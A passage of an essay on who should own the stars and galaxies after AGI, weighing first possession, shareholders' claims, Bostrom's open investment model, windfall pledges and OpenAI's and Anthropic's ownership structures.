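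### The case for first possession

The best argument for first possession is that it might work without a world government, because nobody has to count people, run an auction or decide whose plans are best. Owners might not even need police if, as Sandberg assumes, settlers could destroy their resources rather than surrender them. An invader would then gain nothing by attacking.

But threats like these protect only people who already have something. They don't make owners leave enough for others or settle disputes between two fleets that land on opposite sides of the same galaxy. Locke thought that people form governments largely because property is insecure without an impartial judge and someone to enforce the judgment. Companies may take on these roles in space. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares today's space firms with the East India companies, which exercised state power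 in places their governments could hardly reach. First possession may be able to begin without a world authority, but it could easily lead to one that answers to shareholders.

The rule also rewards people who develop resources. Few companies would build a mine if somebody else could take the ore. Development can also benefit other people. Locke estimated that an acre of farmland produces at least ten times as much as an acre left wild, so a farmer who lives off ten acres instead of a hundred leaves ninety for everyone else. Similarly, asteroid miners might make metals cheaper for people who never leave Earth.

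That is a good reason to let miners keep their ore, but not to let them keep galaxies. Earth could never receive anything from most of the reachable galaxies, however well their owners developed them. The reward would also be far larger than necessary, since a company willing to build a probe in return for one star doesn't need another 100 billion. And Locke thought labour accounted for nearly all the value of farmland, whereas launching one self-copying probe takes a tiny amount of work compared with what the company would get.

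Finally, first possession fits what people already do. In 1993, Sotheby's sold specks of lunar soil that a Soviet probe had brought home. In 2020, NASA agreed to pay a company one dollar for soil it would collect on the Moon, mainly to establish that such sales were legitimate. The countries best placed to mine in space would readily accept this rule because they expect to reach the resources first. Countries that expect to fall behind might accept it for a few mines, but they would have strong reason to sabotage a rival that was about to take the whole solar system.

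Practice on Earth is also a poor guide to fairness. Locke regarded large parts of America as waste that settlers could take because the people living there didn't farm the land as the English did. As far as we know, nobody lives on the asteroids, but whoever defines "use" could still treat a world as free to take when others wanted to preserve it or save it for their descendants.

It would make sense to keep first possession for small amounts of extracted material and replace it before anyone can take much more. *How to make the future better* suggests limits that would begin only when the space economy reached 1% of the Earth's. Countries would have to agree on the replacement well before then. If space industry doubled every month, it would grow from 1% of the Earth's economy to 100% in less than seven months.

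## Contribution to building AI: company shares as claims on the future

If a company launches the first probes to other stars, a rule of first possession would give its shareholders whatever the probes reach. If a government instead auctioned the stars for money, the same shareholders might be the only people rich enough to buy many of them. Either way, someone who acquired shares in an AI company in the 2020s could end up with thousands or millions of galaxies. Supporters of this outcome could argue that these shareholders earned the galaxies by building or financing the AI that made them reachable.

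### From company shares to galaxies

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once AI replaces labour, nearly everything could belong to whoever was richest at the time, or to their heirs. This hasn't happened yet because capital (machines, buildings and anything else productive besides labour) still needs workers. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer. When the rich save more and buy more hammers, each hammer earns less and each worker earns more. In developed countries, owners of capital have usually received 20% to 40% of income, and workers the rest.

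Robots that could do every job would end this. A new robot doesn't need a worker to operate it, so robots would stay useful however many there were. The owners' share of income would then rise towards 100%. Few people own much of the capital that would benefit. The richest 1% of Americans hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households own, and the poorest half hold 1%. Many poorer families have most of their wealth in a house, which contributes nothing to making robots or computer chips.

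Small differences in saving would then have large effects. Suppose two people each own half of the world's capital, which earns 10% a year. One spends half of the earnings, so their wealth grows by 5% a year, and the other spends a tenth, so theirs grows by 9%. After a century, the second person owns 98% of the world's capital.

Attitudes to risk matter too. Suppose investors can bet each year, with a 60% chance of doubling their stake and a 40% chance of losing it. An investor who always bets everything has less than a 1% chance of having any money left after ten years. Given enough time, one who always bets a fifth of their wealth will almost certainly end up richer than everyone who always bets a different fraction. Trammell and Patel conclude that the future would belong to people who start rich, save patiently and take roughly this amount of risk.

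Newcomers would also find it harder to catch up. Today, money can't reliably buy talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and it had more funding for most of its history, but SpaceX has far outperformed it. The best engineers are rare, hard to recognise and often attached to a particular project. With AI, anyone with enough money could run thousands of copies of the best engineer. A gifted person without money would have nothing left to sell, and workers couldn't win concessions by going on strike.

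For the argument to hold, machines must be cheap, plentiful and able to make everything people want, or a close substitute. Governments must keep enforcing existing property rights, even though superintelligence could make those rights worthless, and must fail to agree on a steep worldwide tax on capital. The rich must also not give most of their wealth away or lose it in a disaster. There is some historical support for the assumption about taxes. Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that nearly all large falls in inequality have come from mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or plague.

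The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that an economy with no role for labour is an extreme case. Before it arrives, people and machines will work together, and a tax that discourages investment in machines will lower wages. This is a good reason not to introduce such a tax too early, but it doesn't show that labour will keep its value.

When the argument is applied to galaxies, its bigger gap concerns natural resources. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income. They expect this share to stay low for a long time but eventually to approach 100%, as robots and solar panels fill the available space. Machines would then be cheap, but the matter and energy to run them would be scarce. In the very long run, owning stars would therefore matter more than owning an AI company. An equal division of the stars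 could prevent the outcome that Trammell and Patel fear, unless most people sold their stars to the shareholders first.

### Who owns the AI companies

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and is now a company under a nonprofit's formal control. It was worth $852 billion when *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that it might sell shares to the public. Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history.

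The table lists some of the largest stakes and the powers attached to them. The OpenAI figures come from *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). Amazon's and Google's stakes are projections from just before the IPO, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The other details come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Holder | Economic stake | Control |
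| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | Appoints the board |
| Microsoft | 27% of OpenAI | Doesn't appoint the board |
| Amazon | 14.7% of Anthropic | Generally no votes |
| Google | 13.7% of Anthropic | Generally no votes |
| Anthropic's founders, through a special share | None from that share | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Can elect most of the board |

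The trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their job is to help the company balance profit against its public mission. But the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Money and control could therefore go to different people. If Anthropic owned a galaxy, Amazon would be entitled to about a seventh of anything the company paid out from it, but would have no say in whether the company built cities there or left it empty. The founders would have a lot of influence over that decision. Anyone who argues that the builders deserve a share for their contribution has to specify whether they have earned money, control or both. A good argument for giving them a share of the profits may not justify letting them decide how billions of future people live.

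Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that employees also have large stakes, with shares and options worth over $270 billion at the end of the first day's trading. At $25,000 a galaxy, the upper end of Kwa's range, that would buy about 11 million galaxies, or some 2,000 for each of the company's 5,300 employees. Individual holdings vary widely, and about 600 early employees may each have more than $100 million.

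### Dividing the stars by wealth

Dividing resources in proportion to wealth would treat a dollar in an AI company the same as a dollar in a bank account. The table applies the rates in *If the stars were given out today*, which uses estimates of global wealth from 2022. By those estimates, the median person has a little over $10,000, so the first row assumes $15,000.

| Person | Wealth | Stars in the reachable universe | Stars if only the Milky Way is available |
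| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | $15,000 | 67 billion | 3.3 |
| Average | $54,000 | 240 billion | 12 |
| Elon Musk, end of 2024 | $432 billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 96 million |

The median person would get a little over a quarter of an equal share, while Musk would get about eight million times an equal share. The 26 people with more than $50 billion each would together receive 0.6% of the stars, slightly more than the poorest 39.5% of the world's population combined.

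The result would also change if the division came after AI had made its owners richer. Suppose AI companies account for $5 trillion of the world's $500 trillion in wealth, and their value then rises a hundredfold while everything else stays the same. A founder with $5 billion of AI shares would go from 200,000 galaxies to 10 million. The median person, whose wealth is unchanged, would go from 0.6 of a galaxy to 0.3.

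### Do the builders deserve the stars?

Suppose a company builds AGI a year before its closest rival would have. It can't take credit for everything AGI makes possible, because the rival would have made most of it possible a year later. Ord estimates that a year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, so the company has added about three galaxies to an endowment of 20 billion. It may have done far more good on Earth. About 60 million people die each year, and if its AI cured the main diseases a year sooner, it would save many of them. The company would deserve a very large reward for that, but not ownership of everything that follows, just as saving a patient's life doesn't entitle a surgeon to everything the patient later earns.

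Contributions are also hard to separate. Suppose AGI is worth 90, and building it takes a chip maker and at least one of two AI companies. If the chip maker dropped out, nobody could build AGI, so its contribution seems to be 90. If one AI company dropped out, the other would still build it, so each AI company seems to have contributed nothing.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a better measure in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). It credits each business with the average amount it adds on joining the project, taken over every possible order of joining. The chip maker gets 60 and each of the two AI companies gets 15. With ten AI companies, each would get less than 1. Real chip makers also have rivals, so these numbers aren't a forecast, but a company deserves little credit for doing what its competitors were about to do.

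Much of the work was also unpaid. AI companies train their models on text and code that vast numbers of people wrote for other reasons. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone who had published a million words online would have written about one ten-millionth of that. If a tenth of the endowment went to the writers of training data, this person would receive about 200 galaxies. The shares would be unequal, since someone who had never written anything would get none, but the builders can't fairly leave the writers out. So far the writers have received very little. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies, not for training its models on them.

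Earlier generations contributed even more. Universities carried out much of the early research on neural networks with public money, and in 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for anyone to use. In *UBI and the Flat Tax* (2000), Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who won the Nobel prize in economics, compared incomes in rich and poor countries and concluded that people in rich countries owe about 90% of their income to the knowledge and institutions around them. If the same fraction applied to AI, its builders would have earned a tenth of what it produces. The rest would be an inheritance from earlier generations, and there is no obvious reason to leave it all to a few companies.

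A builder of AI could reply that everyone had access to the same research and only a few people did anything with it, just as a baker owns a loaf without having invented bread. This seems right about the AI itself, but it doesn't extend to the stars, which nobody made, any more than the carpenters who earned wages building Columbus's ships also earned the Americas.

Luck weakens the claim further. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876, and Bell got the patent. Dworkin, who devised the clamshell auction, distinguished between gambles people choose to take and luck they can't avoid. An engineer who accepted shares instead of a higher salary took a gamble and has a fair claim to the winnings. But nobody chose to be the right age to join an AI company in 2021, and someone equally talented born in 1890 never had the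 chance.

Finally, the builders took risks with other people's lives. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. If one company's project adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of extinction, that amounts to 8.3 million expected deaths among the 8.3 billion people alive. When US transport officials decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, they value preventing one death at over $13 million. At that rate, the company would owe the public about $110 trillion, more than a fifth of the world's wealth.

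Investors often defend their profits by pointing out that they could have lost their money. By that argument, everyone alive has also invested in AI, because they could have lost their lives. Hardly any of them agreed to the risk or had a choice about it. They all faced much the same danger, which is a good reason to give them equal shares.

### How much reward would be enough?

A reward can be useful even if nobody deserves it. Investors would not have financed AI without some prospect of profit, and leaving them with nothing would discourage people from financing the next useful technology. But the builders have already done much of the work without needing the promise of a reward as large as a galaxy.

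Companies have kept innovating despite capturing much less than the full value of what they created. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured only about 2% of the benefits of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit for AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026. Suppose its investors thought it had a 5% chance of success and wanted to double their money on average. If it succeeded, they would need 40 times their investment, or $5.6 trillion. At $25,000 a galaxy, that would buy about 226 million galaxies, just over 1% of the total. Reserving that many would reduce everyone else's equal share from 2.41 galaxies to 2.38.

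Most investors would probably prefer a reward they could use sooner. One millionth of the Sun's output is nearly 20 million times the power humanity uses today, and it is hard to imagine anyone refusing to finance an AI company because that reward was too small.

A larger reward could do harm. In Tullock's contest model, each company spends in proportion to the value of the prize. AI companies competing for the whole universe would have a much stronger reason to skip safety tests than companies competing for ordinary profits.

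Once AGI exists, rewards can no longer encourage anyone to build it, and Trammell and Patel note that society will no longer need to let people keep large incomes to make them work hard. Governments should still honour the promises they have made, or later investors won't believe them. But no law has promised the stars to AI shareholders, so governments could announce well in advance that AI shares carry no claim to other stars without breaking a promise or touching investors' ordinary profits.

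### Bostrom's open investment model

Another response to concentrated ownership is to let many more people buy shares. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI with investors from all over the world. The model is for the period before full superintelligence, and Bostrom doesn't present it as a way to divide galaxies, but he expects it to influence whatever arrangement comes next. The people who own the companies then will be in a strong position to claim the stars.

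Anyone with enough money could invest, including pension funds, charities and foreign governments, even China's. Any one country might be allowed to own up to 20% of the shares. Control would depend on the type of share. In Bostrom's illustration, Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry 10 and Class C shares carry 1,000, and all have a claim on profits. Everyone might be able to buy Class A shares. The other classes could be open only to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI, with some Class C shares going to founders. If a company issued a billion Class A shares and a million Class C shares, the Class C holders would have half the votes and about a thousandth of the profits.

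The host government, most likely the United States, would regulate the company and could block unsafe products. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, force foreigners to sell their shares or impose punitive taxes. To make this promise credible, the company could put some of its data centres in other countries. Partner countries might also hold cryptographic keys that let two thirds of them, acting together, shut down the American data centres if the United States seized the company.

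Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than a national project. Americans are only 4.2% of the world's people, so an American government project would exclude almost everyone, even if all Americans had an equal stake. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). The national project scores 0.96, while worldwide share ownership is slightly more equal at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. The comparison assumes that people would own the AI company in the same proportions as they own shares in general, although founders and early investors usually hold far more.

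The case for feasibility is stronger. The model uses existing company law and property rights, so it doesn't have to wait for a treaty. Private investors would supply most of the money. The people who now run AI companies would prefer this model to losing their companies, and rich and powerful people in many countries would have a personal reason to defend the company's independence. Rival governments would have a stake in its success and slightly less reason to race it or sabotage it. A world project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would need huge public funding, and it might be very hard to stop spies from stealing its work.

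Bostrom acknowledges that China would probably continue its own AI programme for fear that the United States would restrict exports of the technology. He adds that other countries might prefer an organisation like Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which member states held shares, because the United States would collect most of the tax on an American company's profits.

Anthropic's IPO was an early test of how much open investment can achieve. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to 20% of the shares were set aside for ordinary investors. That is about $16 billion of stock, or $2 for each person on Earth. A share in the offering cost $83, around four weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day. Public buyers paid $111.50 a share when trading opened, 38 times the average price at which employees could exercise their options. However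 many people invest, the founders' special share carries a majority of the votes on general matters. The public could buy in only after the company had made most of its early gains, and received very little control.

People who couldn't afford shares might still benefit from other people's generosity. Bostrom imagines someone with 1,000 galaxies giving away 0.1% of them. That one galaxy would provide every living person with about ten solar systems, which would be plenty for anyone with satiable preferences, and only one owner would need to be that generous. But Bostrom warns that rich owners might behave differently after such a huge change, and that many people care about how much they have compared with others. Current giving is inconclusive evidence of what owners would do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the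 foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.02% of the value of its OpenAI holdings, although shares in a private company are hard to sell.

The main objection to the model is that it would legitimise the founders' and early investors' ownership of the universe. Under open investment, latecomers have to buy shares from the company or its existing owners, and by doing so they accept that the sellers were entitled to sell. Suppose someone refused to invest in a new AI company because they thought it would make a catastrophe more likely. If the company succeeds, they get nothing, while those who invested despite the danger get galaxies. That is unfair to the person who refused, and it encourages the next generation of investors to ignore such dangers.

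Supporters can reply that founders and investors followed the rules of the time, and that governments shouldn't confiscate what people earned under them. Bostrom's model would also allow higher taxes on the largest fortunes, as long as they fell well short of confiscation. The supporters' argument is a good defence of the builders' right to a fortune on Earth, but it doesn't extend to the stars, because the rules of the time didn't cover who owned them. Governments could adopt Bostrom's model for the companies and still divide the galaxies equally. The founders would then keep their shares and enter the galaxy auction with the same number of tokens as everyone else.

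## Pledges to share the windfall

Even if AI companies' shareholders end up owning the galaxies, they might give many away. Some have already promised to give away most of their wealth. A windfall pledge is a promise to give away part of any extremely large AI profits. It can be a binding contract or just a public statement of intent.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract for AI companies to sign while enormous profits are still unlikely. A company that signed would have to donate part of its profits once they passed a certain fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The threshold is tied to the size of the world economy because AI might make that economy many times larger, and a profit that seems astonishing today might then be ordinary.

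The rates rise in steps, like income tax. In the report's illustration, a company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. A company with profits of 2% of world output would therefore give nothing from the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the last 1%. The total is 0.009% + 0.2% = 0.209% of world output, or about 10% of its profits.

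The table applies the same rates to other companies. The last column assumes that world output is $120 trillion a year, roughly what it is now, and that everyone gets an equal payment.

| Profits as a share of world output | Donation as a share of world output | Donation as a share of profits | Yearly payment per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.004% | 0.8% | $0.58 |
| 2% | 0.209% | 10.5% | $30 |
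| 10% | 1.809% | 18.1% | $262 |
| 50% | 21.809% | 43.6% | $3,150 |

The 20% rate would begin at a profit of $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any company has made. In 2020, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. The largest technology companies have since passed the lowest threshold, but a company that earned $150 billion would owe only $300 million.

The money would go to "distributors", organisations that sign the contract with the company and spend the donations for the benefit of humanity. The public might elect some of the people who run them, and the company might have some influence over the spending. O'Keefe and colleagues would not give all of it as cash, because they think some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar. They don't settle whether each country or each person should get an equal amount.

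The clause would need changes before it could cover galaxies. A company's probes might claim a million galaxies that earned nothing for millions of years, and the company would owe nothing until they did. The brackets could instead apply to the number of galaxies claimed, but a company that claimed all 20 billion would still keep 10.6 billion. Everyone else would get about 1.1 galaxies each, less than half of an equal share.

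### Why a company might sign

Signing early costs very little. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it succeeded, it would owe $488 billion a year. But payments so far off are worth much less today, and the company would probably never have to make them. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected cost in 2019 is about $650 million. For comparison, Gilead, a drug company and the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away about $414 million that year.

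The company would start to benefit immediately. Customers might think better of it, researchers might be more willing to work there, and governments might be less likely to seize its assets or tax it heavily. The report describes a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium while the United States was developing the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

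Company directors have a duty to their shareholders, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law would still allow them to sign a pledge to share the windfall. Courts judge a decision by what it was likely to cost at the time. In 2005, when Facebook was worth about $100 million, it gave Mark Zuckerberg share options that later earned him over $5 billion. That pay would have been absurd if the directors had known what the options would earn, but it was reasonable given what they knew.

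This argument also means companies have to sign early. If the imaginary company's chance of success rose from 1% to 50%, the expected cost would rise from $650 million to over $32 billion, even if the payments were still four decades away. A company nearly certain to succeed would have little reason to sign, and its shareholders could reasonably object if it did.

### Could the company escape?

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars a year would try hard to avoid paying. It might move its profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed, but the contract could apply to the profits of the whole corporate group. It might pay everything to shareholders as dividends, but the law requires companies to allow for their debts first.

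A company that had signed might also sell its AI to one that hadn't. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two thirds of that, leaving $1 trillion for shareholders. If the company sold the AI for $1.5 trillion, the clause would also take two thirds of the proceeds, leaving shareholders only $500 billion. Shareholders would lose by selling at any price below $3 trillion, and at $3 trillion the distributors would still get their full $2 trillion.

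This reply works only if the buyer and seller have different owners. If the same people owned both companies, they could sell the AI to themselves for $300 billion, pay $200 billion to the distributors, and keep an AI worth $3 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues note that courts might treat some transfers within a corporate group as fraud, but the distributors would have to discover the sale and win in court.

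Competition is a harder problem, because a company that promises to share is less likely to win if its rival doesn't. In Tullock's contest model, two companies competing for a prize worth 100 spend 25 each and have an even chance of winning. If both promise to give away half the prize, they spend 12.5 each and their chances stay even. That could make a race safer as well as fairer, since both have less reason to cut corners. But if only one makes the promise, it spends about 11 while its rival spends about 22, and its chance of winning falls to one in three.

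O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributors in shares instead of cash. The company could then attract investors by selling new shares with a stronger claim to its profits than the distributors' shares. But the more profit it promised these investors, the less would remain for the public. A safer solution is for all the leading companies to sign the pledge together.

The most serious objection is that a company with such profits would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and could bribe, threaten or ignore judges. The report proposes paying the distributors' legal fees, giving them part of the company, and letting them use any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. But the company would have built the AI and could tamper with it. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that they can't completely prevent such abuses, and that the clause depends on the rule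 of law surviving.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI adopted a different kind of windfall pledge in 2019. It capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own ordinary shares that rise in value with the company. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

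How the two arrangements differ in dividing money depends on how successful the company becomes. If investors had put in $10 billion, all with returns capped at 100 times their investment, they could receive at most $1 trillion. The table compares what the nonprofit would get under this cap with what it would get from a 26% stake, excluding the warrant.

| Total eventually paid out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
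| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $500 trillion | $499 trillion | $130 trillion |

If OpenAI is only moderately successful, the nonprofit does better under the new arrangement. But if the company became rich enough to buy the whole reachable universe at $25,000 a galaxy, the old cap would have limited investors to 40 million galaxies and left the nonprofit almost 20 billion. Its 26% under the new arrangement would give it 5.2 billion. The public therefore loses most from the change in the situation a windfall pledge is meant for. The warrant would return some of the loss, but OpenAI doesn't say how much.

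OpenAI wanted the new structure partly to raise more money, without which it might never have made a windfall to share. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, says the company negotiated for nearly a year with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and made several changes. So the original promise had some legal force, since officials could bargain for the public, but they couldn't, or didn't, keep the cap. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

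At the end of 2025, the Foundation already had $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times account of its latest tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its first big commitment is $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. It gave away little in 2025, but a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), says that it approved $1 billion of grants over the last eight months of 2026 and has paid out several hundred million.

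The Foundation also appoints the company's board, so unlike most charities, it has control as well as money. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that these ties alarm other nonprofits, and that more than 60 organisations have joined a coalition to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. If the company claimed a galaxy, largely the same people would be running the company and deciding how much of the galaxy the public should have.

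### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the pledge in a January 2026 essay, in which he also warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fortune, 2026).

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the IPO price of $83, 80% of their combined holdings is worth about $112 billion. That is around 7% of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation, or $13 for every person on Earth. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Pollard cites a rough estimate that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion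 a year to intended giving, about $4.50 a person.

If Anthropic owned all the reachable galaxies, the founders' gift and the fund would together be worth about 2.5 billion of them, or 0.3 of a galaxy per person, which is an eighth of an equal share. It would still be a very large gift, and few rich people have promised to give away such a large part of their wealth.

However, the founders could change their minds. Anthropic's IPO filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Similar promises have a mixed record. Billionaires who join the Giving Pledge promise to give away at least half of their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies found in 2025 that only 8 of the 22 deceased American signatories had kept that promise. And if the founders lived for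 millions of years, they could put off giving indefinitely without breaking a pledge that has no deadline.

The pledge covers the founders' wealth but not their control of the company. Their special voting share would let them give away most of their ordinary shares and still decide what Anthropic does. They could make the gift more secure by moving the shares into an independent charity now, because US law generally doesn't let donors take such gifts back.

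### A moon for everyone

In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander argues that small gifts would be enough. He addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that AI will trap them in a "permanent underclass" unless they get rich first. Amodei has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to less fortunate people. So even if a few AI owners captured everything, Alexander writes, the worst outcome for these readers would be owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

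The arithmetic is sound. If Amodei had only ten galaxies, the gift would be one galaxy, as in Bostrom's example. If that galaxy had 100 billion stars, and even one in twelve had a suitable moon, there would be a moon for everyone alive. A moon the size of ours, at Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, would receive about 600 times as much power as humanity uses today.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Alexander argues that if AI makes the economy 100 times larger, the rich could keep people as well off as they are now by sharing 1% of everything. If the economy grows a million times larger, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so Alexander expects the world to meet these targets.

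That comparison is too optimistic for people outside rich countries, because most of this money stays at home. Rich governments spend only about 0.3% of national income on foreign aid, which would miss the 1% target but is 3,000 times what the 0.0001% target requires. Alexander's argument is therefore much stronger once people can use the resources of space than in the first years after AGI. Alexander accepts that many people could have a very bad time before the economy has grown enough.

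Whether a small gift is enough also depends on what people want. Suppose the owners of the universe divide part of it equally among 8.3 billion people, and each galaxy has 100 billion stars. The satiable person's satisfaction follows the same formula as before, but with stars instead of galaxies, so one star leaves them half satisfied. The last column compares a linear person's satisfaction with what they would have had from an equal division of everything.

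| Part given away | Stars per person | Satiable person's satisfaction | Linear person's satisfaction, compared with an equal division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One galaxy | 12 | 92% | 0.000000005% |
| 0.0001% | 240,000 | 99.9996% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 2.4 billion | Almost 100% | 1% |
| 10% | 24 billion | Almost 100% | 10% |

A satiable person does almost as well if the owners are slightly generous as if they are extremely generous, but a linear person's gain is proportional to the share the owners give away. If the owners shared 0.0001% of the universe, someone who wanted to create as many happy lives as possible could create only a millionth as many as if the whole universe were divided equally. Personal wealth wouldn't make up for the difference, because they don't want the stars for their own comfort.

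However, a linear person with altruistic aims might not need to own the stars. If Amodei used the other nine galaxies to create happy lives, someone who wanted exactly that would have little to complain about. A linear person would lose only if the owners had different values, or if that person wanted the resources for themselves, perhaps to live as long as possible.

Alexander recognises that some people might resent a neighbour whose moon is 20% bigger than theirs. More importantly, he treats rule by a handful of AI owners as a serious danger that people should fight, apart from the question of whether they will be poor. Owning a moon wouldn't protect anyone from that danger, because the moon's owner would depend on the galaxy's owner for light and safety, and would have little recourse if the galaxy's owner decided to take the star apart.

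### Receiving income and controlling resources

People can be rich without controlling any of the resources that make them rich. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing AI profits as a separate goal from the other things people mean by making AI democratic. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares AI profits but leaves private companies in control of AI.

The difference between sharing profits and sharing ownership would matter more in space than on Earth. Suppose a company owns 1,000 galaxies and has promised the public 20% of its profits. If the company fills every galaxy with monuments to its founders and sells nothing, it makes no profit and the public gets nothing. If the public instead owned 200 of the galaxies, it could decide what happened there, whatever the company did with the other 800.

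In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank ways of sharing wealth by how much control each gives people over capital. The table lists them from least control to most.

| Arrangement | What people get | Who controls the capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | Whatever the owners choose to give | The owners |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments from the government | The owners, subject to laws and taxes |
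| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services from capital the state owns | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, and the dividends | Each person, if the shares carry votes |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines of their own that they can shut down | Each person, directly |

People might need control to keep their income. Trammell and Ho describe the worry that democracy and the welfare state grew partly because the rich needed workers, who could strike. Once robots do all the work, people who live on a basic income can't threaten to strike if the government cuts it. A switch that shut down some of the robots would give these people something like that power, although Trammell and Ho accept that such switches could be very dangerous.

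Trammell and Ho also give a good reason not to be too pessimistic. Rich countries already support many people who don't work, especially the elderly, and taxpayers keep the system going by punishing those who cheat. Philanthropy might last in a similar way if rich people refused to deal with anyone who stopped giving. But a shock or a new agreement among the rich could end it, and Trammell and Ho don't know of anyone who proposes relying on it.

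A basic income is more secure than philanthropy because governments can force people to pay taxes. However, a government can tax a company only where it can enforce the tax, which makes a basic income less secure in space. Shareholders have a right to dividends wherever the company goes, but they also need somebody to enforce that right. A kill switch would also be of little use at a distance, so people who wanted to control other galaxies would have to put their instructions in the probes before launch.

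People should therefore get control of nearby resources as well as income from them. Shares in the Sun's output could carry votes on how companies use it, and people could act on any broken promise within hours. Votes would matter less in the farthest galaxies, where only the probes' instructions would count.

In June 2026, Anthropic published proposals for how the government could respond to different levels of unemployment. For "unprecedented" disruption, it listed basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing company ownership, according to Fortune (2026).

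Taking control of existing companies would be expensive and difficult. O'Keefe and colleagues note that boards often have defences against anyone who tries to buy more than 10% or 15% of the shares, and that Alphabet's voting structure makes it impossible to buy control. If the US government took the shares by force, it might have to compensate the owners.

None of these obstacles applies to the stars, because nobody owns them yet. Governments could put them in a public fund from the start, so the public wouldn't have to buy them back or rely on their owners' generosity. But a sovereign wealth fund normally belongs to one country, so it would leave out most of the world's people.

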